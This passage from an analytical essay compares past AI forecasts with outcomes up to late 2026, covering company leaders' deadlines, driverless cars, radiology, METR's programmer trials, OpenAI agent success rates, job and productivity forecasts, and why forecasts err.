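Many of the forecasts Todd graded in October had deadlines at the end of 2026 or later, so he could already tell if one of these was too low, but not if it was too high. He says his own median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' annualized revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. He also notes that most forecasters, including him, were right to expect little effect on economic output and employment so far.

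Cotra answered the AI Digest survey on 13 December 2024. She later wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated scores on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, on which OpenAI announced a jump to about 24% a week after she answered. She underestimated revenue, forecasting $17 billion against an actual $30.5 billion. People are usually thought to underestimate test scores and overestimate practical value, but Cotra did the reverse.

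Part of her revenue error came from the survey's outdated starting figure, which she gives as about $4.5 billion. She had multiplied it by about 3.8. Multiplying the likelier starting figure, $6.4 billion, by the same amount gives about $24 billion, which would have been 21% too low instead of 44%.

### Company leaders and their deadlines

The table lists some dated statements by company leaders, for comparison with Todd's claim that they were only slightly too optimistic. If six months can become 18, a prediction may take three times as long as forecast to come true. The last column applies this factor to longer forecasts too, which Todd did not do.

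| Statement | Original deadline | Three times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any one person, probably | end of 2025 | about spring 2029 |
| Sam Altman, January 2025: AI agents may "join the workforce" | end of 2025 | end of 2027 |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, January 2026: AI does most software engineering in six to 12 months | January 2027 | January 2029 |

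Musk's forecast failed. An AI smarter than any person would be close to top-expert-dominating AI, which even *AI 2027* still placed in the future as of November 2026. Altman's forecast is harder to grade because he said "may". According to the Observer, agents had become very good at coding and research, but shopping and browsing agents had struggled to attract users.

Amodei's 90% forecast is the best example in support of Todd's rule. In January 2026, ten months after the forecast, the head of Anthropic's coding product said that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. But this was a loose remark about one company, which sells the tool, and it doesn't show that AI writes 90% of code elsewhere. Amodei's later forecast has two months left.

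The first three forecasts all missed their original deadlines, or at best came true in a weak sense, so Todd was right that leaders expect things too soon. "Only a little" fits Amodei's claim about code if he meant his own company. It doesn't fit Musk's 20-month forecast, which was already about 11 months late. The rule is also so flexible that it can be used to excuse Musk's forecast until 2029.

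Anthropic expects "powerful AI" by early 2027, meaning AI that would surpass Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work alone for days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction, tried to define the prediction precisely enough to test, and explained why it was unlikely to come true.

### What outside graders would add

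The website AI Forecast Ledger grades other people's forecasts in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), and had settled five of twelve by August 2026. It counted the forecast of a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal as a success and marked Musk's forecast, Altman's, Amodei's 90% forecast and an older one about radiologists as misses. An outside grader has no forecast of its own to defend, but the site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its success rate of one in five is weak evidence about company leaders' forecasts in general. Altman's forecast was also hedged, and another grader might not have marked it simply as "missed".

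An independent grader could have listed the claims in *AI 2027* in April 2025, fixed their weights, and kept the old claims in the score. The same person could have graded a scenario of slow progress by the same rules. Without that comparison, readers can't tell from a pace of 75% whether the authors did better than people who expected much less from AI. The authors' grades look far less generous than the ones Kurzweil gave himself, but only another grader could measure the difference.

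Hundreds of people answered the same questions in the AI Digest survey, so their forecasts could be ranked against each other. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Kokotajlo, who placed 41st, ranked 8th among the 138 people who answered before OpenAI's announcement about o3. Lifland kept his own name off the leaderboard because he had chosen the scoring method and was in charge of settling the questions, but his colleagues' ranks still depended on his decisions.

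Authors can also make their forecasts easier for others to grade. Cotra listed five things AI would probably be able to do by the end of 2026, such as organizing a child's birthday party, and five it probably would not, such as organizing a wedding with 100 guests. She was about 80% confident in each prediction and expected to get about four right in each list. If the five outcomes in a list were independent and her confidence was justified, she would have only about a 6% chance of getting two or fewer right. She plans to ask friends who know current AI well to judge the tasks that are too expensive to test.

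## Forecasts of practical use compared with what happened

One question on Cotra's list for 2026 is whether AI can organize a child's birthday party, a job that no benchmark covers. Forecasts about ordinary work like this have often been too optimistic, whereas tournament forecasters mostly underestimated AI's test scores. Car companies promised driverless taxis years too early, and programmers in one experiment believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

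A machine can do well on a test without changing the work for several reasons. The test may leave out part of the job, and then the machine will disappoint even people who try hard to use it. By 2018, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models beat people on a reading test but were still useless for most tasks. Adoption may also be slow, even though the machine works well for those who use it. Or the forecaster may have been wrong about when the machine would be good enough.

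### Driverless cars

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave driving as an example of work that computers would struggle to take over. They wrote that a left turn against oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it is "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" a driver follows. Six years later, Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles with only occasional human control. Nobody has yet written out a full set of rules for driving, and driverless cars depend heavily on programs that learned from examples. Levy and Murnane underestimated machines because they judged what computers would be able to do by how hard it was to write the rules.

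Company leaders then made the opposite mistake.

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people can ride in self-driving cars | 2017 | Waymo, formerly Google's car project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
| Ford, 2016: a ride service using cars without steering wheels | 2021 | Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
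| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016: most Lyft rides in driverless cars | 2021 | most rides still have a human driver |
| Elon Musk, 2019: a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Tesla began a small service in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

Brin's forecast was about three years too early, if one service in part of one metropolitan area counts as fulfilling it. The others forecast large-scale use, and their errors are larger and still growing.

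A car can perform well in a demonstration long before a company can safely send it out without a driver. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how much driving would show that a car is as safe as a human driver. If people die at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. Google's cars had driven 140,000 miles in 2010, about a two-thousandth of that. Waymo sent out cars without drivers before reaching 275 million miles, relying partly on simulations and on counts of less serious crashes.

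By early 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Uber, which operates in some 70 countries, had about 600 times as many. In the 2010s the forecasters were wrong about the technology. Since then the cars have worked well enough to carry passengers, and slow adoption explains more of the shortfall. Before it can expand, a company has to pay for the cars, test them in each new city and get permission to run them.

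### Radiology

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten, a period that ended in November 2026.

Demand for radiologists has grown. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programs offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year, and that radiologists' average income was about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Hospitals that had followed Hinton's advice would have been short of staff by the early 2020s, because a radiologist trains for about five years after medical school.

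Hinton was closer to the truth about reading images. American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology by 2025. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

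However, reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time on it and the rest on tasks such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI did all the reading and nothing else changed, each radiologist could handle 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.56 times as many patients. A hospital with 56% more patients to scan would then need the same number of radiologists. Adoption was also slow, with only about half of radiologists using AI at all in 2024. But faster adoption alone would not have made Hinton's advice right, because he had treated one task as the whole job.

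### METR's trial with experienced programmers

In early 2025 METR, the group that measures time horizons, ran a randomized trial with 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features. The tasks took about two hours on average. For each one, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

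The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. METR also asked outside economists, who predicted a cut of 39%, and outside AI researchers, who predicted 38%. Instead, the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Even after the trial, the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

This is the clearest case of people overestimating AI's practical value, but the trial was small. METR's 95% range for the slowdown was 2% to 39%. The programmers also knew their own code unusually well, which left less for AI to contribute. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, says in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* that the trial measured only time, which is one aspect of productivity, and could not explain why the programmers misjudged it. Quentin Anthony, who took part, compared using AI to choosing to press a button with a 1% chance of fixing everything because it is more fun than the hard alternative.

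Slow adoption can't explain the result, since the programmers had the tools and used them. The benchmarks of the time probably measured the wrong thing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved more than 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. When METR later had an agent using the same model attempt 18 tasks from the projects in the trial, it passed the projects' automatic tests on 38%, but none of its work was ready to use because of problems such as poor documentation or inadequate tests of its own.

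METR repeated the experiment with newer tools in late 2025. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both results were compatible with no effect. By then many programmers were unwilling to work without AI. Moon (2026) notes that participants chose which tasks to submit based on how well they thought AI would suit each task. They held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the true saving was probably larger. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, reports that METR thinks AI is making programmers more productive but that METR can't measure this reliably with the same design.

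The 2025 slowdown is therefore out of date as an estimate of how AI affects programmers' speed. The gap between perceived and measured effects still matters because much of the newer evidence relies on self-reports. In a post on surveys, METR (2026) puts the average overestimate at 40 percentage points and says that surveys have tended to find larger gains than field experiments.

Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 also looks much too high outside his own company. Moon cites industry data from early 2026 in which AI had written 26.9% of the code in use, up from 22% a quarter earlier.

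### Minutes or hours

In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared time horizons with new data from AI companies. He calculated that AI completes 80% of real tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave about six and nine hours, which are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

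OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes where much of the data comes from. OpenAI estimated how long a person would need for each task its researchers gave to coding agents, and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's November follow-up gives the share that agents completed on their own.

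| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last two rows are rough calculations from the first two. They take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths, and assume, as METR does for its time horizons, that the logarithm of the odds of success falls by a fixed amount whenever the task doubles in length. In October the log-odds were

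ln(0.46/0.54) ≈ −0.16 and ln(0.35/0.65) ≈ −0.62,

a fall of 0.46 for one doubling. A success rate of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, which is 1.55 above the first figure. To get there, the task has to halve in length about 3.4 times, from 2.8 hours to 16 minutes.

Naam got the same figure from OpenAI's data in a different way. He raised the success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. He says other reasonable adjustments would not change his conclusions much.

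The lengths are this short largely because they are measured at 80% success. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR's first results for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The 80% figure in the table is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the length at 80% success would be 24 minutes instead of 16, while the length at 50% would hardly change. Naam's own estimate should be less sensitive because he worked from charts with more task lengths.

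Naam's extrapolated hours are more doubtful. He used a rule that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The longest 80% horizon that METR had published by May was 3 hours 6 minutes, only 12 times his figure for OpenAI and 21 times his figure for Google. Models have improved since May, so the gap between current benchmark results and real work is probably larger than those ratios.

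Some of this gap was expected. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the code, and Naam says an expert in that code could be up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten would reduce his ratios of 33 and 41 to 3.3 and 4.1. The rest of the gap probably reflects a difference in the tasks. Benchmark tasks have to be ones that a computer can grade, and these are tidier than a researcher's daily work. Slow adoption is not the reason, since OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October.

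Naam also argues that the gap is growing and that AI is improving at real work much more slowly than forecasters assumed. The table's figures for 80% success support him, since the implied length would take about 19 months to double. At 50% success it doubled in about five months, a rate between METR's benchmark rates since 2019 and since 2024. Agents became much better at long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones, so a forecast can look right or wrong depending on the success rate it specifies.

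Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. The company warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The figures understate the improvement if researchers now give agents harder work, or overstate it if they have learned to avoid tasks the agents do badly.

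### How unreliable agents can speed up research

An agent can be useful even if it succeeds less than 80% of the time. Suppose a task takes a person *T* minutes, an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and instructing the agent and checking its result take *c* minutes. If the person redoes every failed task, the expected time is *c* + (1 − *p*)*T*, so delegating saves time whenever *c* is less than *pT*. For a three-hour task with a 46% chance of success, delegating saves time if instructing and checking take less than 83 minutes. For a 16-minute task with an 80% chance, the limit is about 13 minutes. Agents can therefore save the most time on the tasks they fail most often.

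This calculation assumes that people notice the failures. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, work that OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting. Even so, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers in a company poll preferred the latest model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. METR's trial is a reason not to rely too much on such opinions, but a preference this strong would be surprising if the agents were wasting the researchers' time.

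METR's November report on Anthropic is a bigger challenge to Naam because METR tried to measure the pace of progress itself. According to Zvi, METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) from scores since October 2025 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Staff said AI was helping mainly as an assistant, not by working alone. The report is therefore compatible with Naam's figures for OpenAI and Google, since a company can speed up with agents that need a lot of supervision.

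It is less clear that AI doubled the pace. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks, the same limitation Naam criticizes in benchmarks. METR also thought that Anthropic's earlier progress might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Naam adds that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors for part of the period, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

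OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the index, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is 17% faster, though the periods overlap and the two versions may not be comparable.

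In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates, saying that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

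Records of finished code don't rely on self-report. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. In Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that AI is speeding up the company's research, but that it is "hard to say exactly how much".

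Naam has good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate how long an agent can be left alone with real work. A six-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI will reliably do most of a working day's tasks. But his data can't rule out that AI assistance will greatly accelerate research, because they measure success on individual tasks, not the overall speed of research.

### Productivity, jobs and growth

The writer Richard Hanania thinks the prediction that AI would get much better very quickly has clearly come true. He separates this from the prediction that AI would transform the world, and asks where the growth and the job losses are. A year earlier, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) had similarly observed that AI passed the popular version of the Turing test and "not much about the world changed".

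Some of the best-known forecasts of job losses were about what machines could do rather than how employers would use them. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. American employers added about 20 million jobs over the next ten years. That refutes the popular reading that half of all jobs would disappear, but Frey and Osborne had said they were not estimating how many jobs machines would actually replace.

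In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. American unemployment was still about 4.4% in early 2026. The five-year period has not ended, but the earliest version of the forecast has failed.

Studies of individual workers have found small effects so far, with one possible exception. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that, two years after ChatGPT came out, AI chatbots had not changed average earnings or hours by more than 2%. In the United States, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed workers. This fall fits Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs better than the national unemployment rate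 does. But interest rates and earlier overhiring by technology companies also affected many of these jobs, and economists disagree about how much of the fall AI caused.

For the whole economy, forecasts made from similar evidence differ greatly. In 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years. A year later Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated the ten-year gain in American total factor productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labor and capital, by multiplying the share of work that companies would profitably hand to AI by the average saving in cost:

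4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%.

Both inputs could be far too low. The savings came from experiments with early chatbots, and the share of work came from an estimate of what companies could profitably automate within ten years. If AI agents doubled both the savings and the share, the gain would quadruple to about 2.6%. American productivity has grown faster since 2023 than in the 2010s, but nobody can yet say how much of the increase AI caused, and both ten-year forecasts run into the 2030s.

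Revenue is the main practical measure on which forecasters have clearly underestimated AI. It can grow very quickly without showing up in national statistics. The AI Digest respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, but the actual figure was only about 0.1% of American output.

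## Why forecasts err and whether past error can be corrected for

Forecasters in 2021 greatly underestimated the next year's score on the MATH benchmark, car companies promised driverless taxis years too early, and even AI enthusiasts missed the industry's 2025 revenue by almost half. No single bias explains errors in both directions. People have proposed several narrower causes, each of which should produce errors in some forecasts but not others.

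### Judging difficulty by human effort

Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that it is comparatively easy to get computers to match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, since seeing and moving draw on a billion years of experience encoded in the brain, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems hard only because people have not mastered it yet. Forecasters who judge difficulty by human effort will therefore predict laundry-folding machines too early and machines that do advanced mathematics too late.

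Researchers in the 2016 survey made both mistakes. They predicted that robots would handle laundry sooner than they did, and that AI would beat the best Putnam students about 25 years later than it did. Moravec's paradox explains forecasts about board games less well. People find both chess and Go hard, yet Simon and Newell expected a machine chess champion much too soon and Hut expected a machine Go champion much too late. Image recognition was a standard example of a task easy for people and hard for machines until neural networks improved it dramatically around 2012. Most of the ideas behind those networks dated from before Moravec's book.

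*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested the claim and that it mostly reflects which tasks researchers find interesting. They seldom discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Suppose there are a hundred tasks of each of these two kinds, a hundred that are easy only for people, and a hundred that are easy only for machines. Human difficulty then doesn't predict machine difficulty. But if you drop the first two kinds, every remaining task that is hard for people is easy for machines. The essay goes too far in denying the paradox any predictive power, because the paradox correctly predicts that machines would do well on the Putnam mathematics competition before they could do laundry, though not when. Human effort is a better guide within one kind of work, and METR relies on this for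 its time horizons when it ranks software tasks by how long an expert needs.

### Treating a missing method as a barrier

Newcomb, Dreyfus, and Levy and Murnane each based their doubts on something nobody knew how to do. Dreyfus saw no way to define danger exactly in chess, and Levy and Murnane saw no way to write the rules for a left turn. People still can't do either, but programmers succeeded by searching further ahead and by letting programs learn from examples. The mistake of assuming that machines needed the missing method explains impossibility claims better than it explains errors in tournaments, where people give probabilities and seldom call anything impossible.

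In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky suggested that researchers who put general AI decades away are reporting how hard it would be to build with today's tools. He asked people on Twitter how old a result in neural networks must be before one graduate student could reproduce it in a week, and the most common answer was five years. The poll was informal, but it shows how quickly a researcher's sense of difficulty goes out of date.

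A missing method can still be a good reason to expect a delay, but it doesn't show how long the delay will last. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" warned that larger models alone would make slow progress on the dataset and that better algorithms would be necessary. The warning was largely right, but the improvements arrived within about fifteen months.

### Expecting a fast trend to slow down

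After a sudden advance, forecasters have to guess whether the new pace will last, and many experts recently guessed that it would not. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, one reason was that more than two-thirds of the gain from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came from giving them more time to think. Companies could not repeat that increase without many more chips, so analysts expected slower progress. The argument was sensible, but Epoch's index has not slowed since.

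In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra describes a similar error. In January, the long-run trend implied a 50% time horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress looked faster. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March she expected more than 100 hours by December. Her January forecast may never be clearly scored, because METR's tasks are too short to measure such horizons well.

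*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that progress follows S-shaped curves, one for basic language models and another for reasoning, and will level off unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning. Of the three versions the paper compared, the S-shaped one fitted past results best. But the test used the same few models that the curves had been fitted to, and if progress doesn't level off, a defender of the forecast can always say that another breakthrough happened.

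Expecting a slowdown is sometimes right. Simon and Newell assumed that the rapid early success of programs like the Logic Theorist would continue, and their chess forecast was thirty years too early. Expecting a slowdown also doesn't explain the 2021 MATH forecast, because the best score had hardly moved and forecasters had no fast trend to doubt.

### Incentives to promise and to doubt

Company leaders tend to promise AI sooner than it arrives, and people who publish predictions name earlier dates than people who answer surveys. One would expect both patterns if bold forecasts bring money or attention.

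Other people gain by sounding cautious. Yudkowsky describes a conference panel that mostly agreed general AI was very far off. He asked the panelists for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. The specific question made them more careful. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One said unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other said scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. A program reached about 70% within months, but that forecast seems to have held for the two years, since programs did not reach 90% until later in 2019.

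Forecasters' incentives don't explain the largest tournament errors, because Hypermind paid its forecasters for accuracy and they still anticipated only 13% of the first year's gain on MATH. Forecasters can also misjudge other people's incentives. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, many respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on the cybersecurity test Cybench for fear of scrutiny, which probably contributed to their 20-point underestimate.

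### Reading percentage scores as straight lines

Because a percentage score cannot exceed 100%, forecasters often assume that the log-odds of a correct answer, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], rise steadily, rather than the score itself. If the log-odds rise by 2 a year, the odds multiply by e², or about 7.4, each year. A score of 5% means odds of 0.053. A year later the odds are 0.389, which is a score of 0.389/1.389, or 28%.

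| Year | Log-odds | Score | Forecast that repeats the previous year's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.94 | 5.0% | |
| 1 | −0.94 | 28.0% | |
| 2 | 1.06 | 74.2% | 51.0% |
| 3 | 3.06 | 95.5% | 120.4% |

A forecaster who expects the first year's gain of 23 points to repeat predicts 51% for the second year, 23 points below the actual score of 74%. Repeating the second year's gain of 46 points gives an impossible 120% for the third year, when even 100% would be too high. Straight-line extrapolation therefore underestimates scores while they are low and overestimates them once they are high.

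MATH fits the example at first. The log-odds of the score rose from −2.60 to 0.01 in fifteen months, or about 2.1 a year. At that rate the score would have reached 89% by June 2023. A straight line gave 85%, which was closer to the actual score of 69.6%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compared several curves with the record scores on MATH over time and found that a straight line fitted best. But it had only nine points to fit, and its method penalizes more complicated curves, so this doesn't show that scores rise in straight lines.

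The 2025 survey allows another test. The last column adds 2 to the log-odds of each starting score.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Log-odds plus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 80% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 90% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 13% |

The rule is almost exact for Cybench and OSWorld and far too low for FrontierMath. Its average error is about 10 points, the same as the respondents'. Starting from the 24% that OpenAI announced for o3 during the survey doesn't help, because the rule then gives 70% for FrontierMath, which is too high. Log-odds keep forecasts between 0% and 100% and show why a small early gain can matter, but the forecaster still has to guess the rate of progress.

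### Whether to move dates earlier

If past forecasts consistently erred in the same way, new ones can be adjusted to compensate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a "persistent pattern" of researchers expecting breakthroughs later than they come, and warns that governments and companies therefore plan for slower progress than they get. The AI researcher surveys give some support for correcting this error, since their estimated date for high-level machine intelligence moved earlier in each new round.

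Cotra's check of her ten task forecasts for 2026 shows how a correction might work. By August, AI systems had finished two Pokémon games and earned full marks at the Mathematical Olympiad, but none was close to organizing a wedding. In Planned Obsolescence, she estimated that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. At that rate, a milestone forecast to take twelve months would take eight or nine. The same correction would shorten the 18-year wait for HLMI in the 2024 survey to 12 to 14 years, moving the date from 2042 to between about 2036 and 2038.

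Cotra didn't think she should "mechanically" raise her probabilities for more extreme milestones, such as the automation of AI research. She had chosen the tasks on her list partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Benchmarks have a similar bias, because researchers prefer tests on which they expect measurable progress. Her errors also varied by subject, with mathematics well ahead of her predictions and video and logistics roughly on track. A single multiplier would not have corrected all her predictions, and there is even less reason to expect one to correct an 18-year forecast.

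Correcting for last year's error can make this year's forecast worse. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on almost every benchmark, so raising them would have increased most of her errors, though it would have helped on revenue. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 16 settled numerical questions and found that progress was faster than predicted on eight and slower on the other eight, though it also counted outcomes that made AI less safe as "faster". Forecasters may also have already corrected themselves. In the 2025 survey, people who answered before o3's FrontierMath score came out guessed too low and those who answered afterwards guessed too high, so an upward correction would have helped only the first group.

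### Why ten questions are not ten tests

Suppose ten benchmark results all come in above the median forecast. If the forecasts were good and the results independent, the chance of this would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. But one new training method can raise all ten scores. Imagine that half of all years bring such a method. In those years each result has a 90% chance of beating its median, and in other years a 10% chance. Each median is still correct, since a result beats it half the time overall. The chance that all ten do so is now

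½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 17%.

The correlation between any two results in this example is ρ = 0.64. A standard formula for the number of independent results that would carry as much information about the average is

*n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] = 10/(1 + 9 × 0.64) ≈ 1.5.

The case for a correction depends heavily on whether the surprises are independent. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that forecasters are unbiased or that results beat their median forecasts 80% of the time. Ten independent surprises would raise the probability of bias from 50% to 99%. If the ten were so correlated that they carried only as much evidence as one and a half independent surprises, the probability would rise to only about 67%. Epoch found that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate closely with scores on the other three benchmarks in the 2025 survey, so the benchmarks are less independent than their subjects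 suggest.

The underlying measurements overlap as well. Costa's *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) audited the public data on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Of 71 substantive measurements, 52 came from METR's time-horizon program. The measurements were so unevenly spread across sources that they were equivalent to having fewer than two equally represented sources. Costa does not blame METR, but researchers can't detect a fault in a set of tasks from 52 results that all rely on it.

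Forecasts based on computing power have little data to draw on. Only seven of the 62 systems in Costa's sample had both a time horizon and an estimate of the computation used in training. The 35 open-weight systems, whose trained networks anyone can download, had no time horizons because METR had not tested them. Most of the closed systems lacked computing figures because their makers no longer publish them.

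Costa also compared seven systems' results on METR's old and new versions of the time horizon. A doubling on the old scale corresponded to roughly a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so a trend that doubled every seven months on the old scale would seem to double every 5.8 months on the new one, without any change in the AI systems. The uncertainty is large, with a range of about 5.0 to 6.9 months. The audit is a preprint by one person with a hand-picked sample, so its percentages don't describe the whole field. Even so, a forecaster who compares an old prediction with a new score may be correcting partly for a change of scale.

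### The fire-alarm essay

In his essay, Yudkowsky argues that people who wait for an agreed sign that general AI is close will wait too long. He cites a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room while students completed a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. In his view, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it makes leaving socially acceptable. He expects no such alarm for AI, because people will be able to dispute every sign until general AI exists. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his conclusion that people must act despite the uncertainty or risk acting too late to help much.

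His historical argument relies on two main examples. Wilbur Wright said that flight was fifty years away two years before he flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky concludes that "I don't see how to do it" feels much the same fifty years before a breakthrough as two years before. If so, the ratio

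P(experts see no way | two years left) / P(experts see no way | fifty years left)

is close to 1, and the experts' doubt hardly helps to tell the two situations apart. This undermines confident forecasts that AI is far away, but it gives no reason to think that AI is near.

The examples in Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) are weaker than they first appear. Wright's remark about flight may have been a joke. The 90% confidence against a chain reaction attributed to Fermi comes from another physicist's memory of him calling it a remote possibility, perhaps 10%, and a single surprise can't refute a 10% forecast. People also remember failed doubts and forget justified ones. Yudkowsky admits that many people said flight was decades away when it was. A MetaFilter reader objected that AI had "the exact opposite problem", since people had been saying it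 was ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive.

A commenter on LessWrong compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1, where the expected wait is always twenty more rolls, even just before the 1 appears. If a technology has the same chance of arriving each year and a median wait of fifty years, the chance that it arrives within two years is

1 − 2^(−2/50) ≈ 2.7%,

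or about one in 37. If experts correctly say "fifty years" about many such technologies, a few will arrive almost at once, and those are the ones that people remember.

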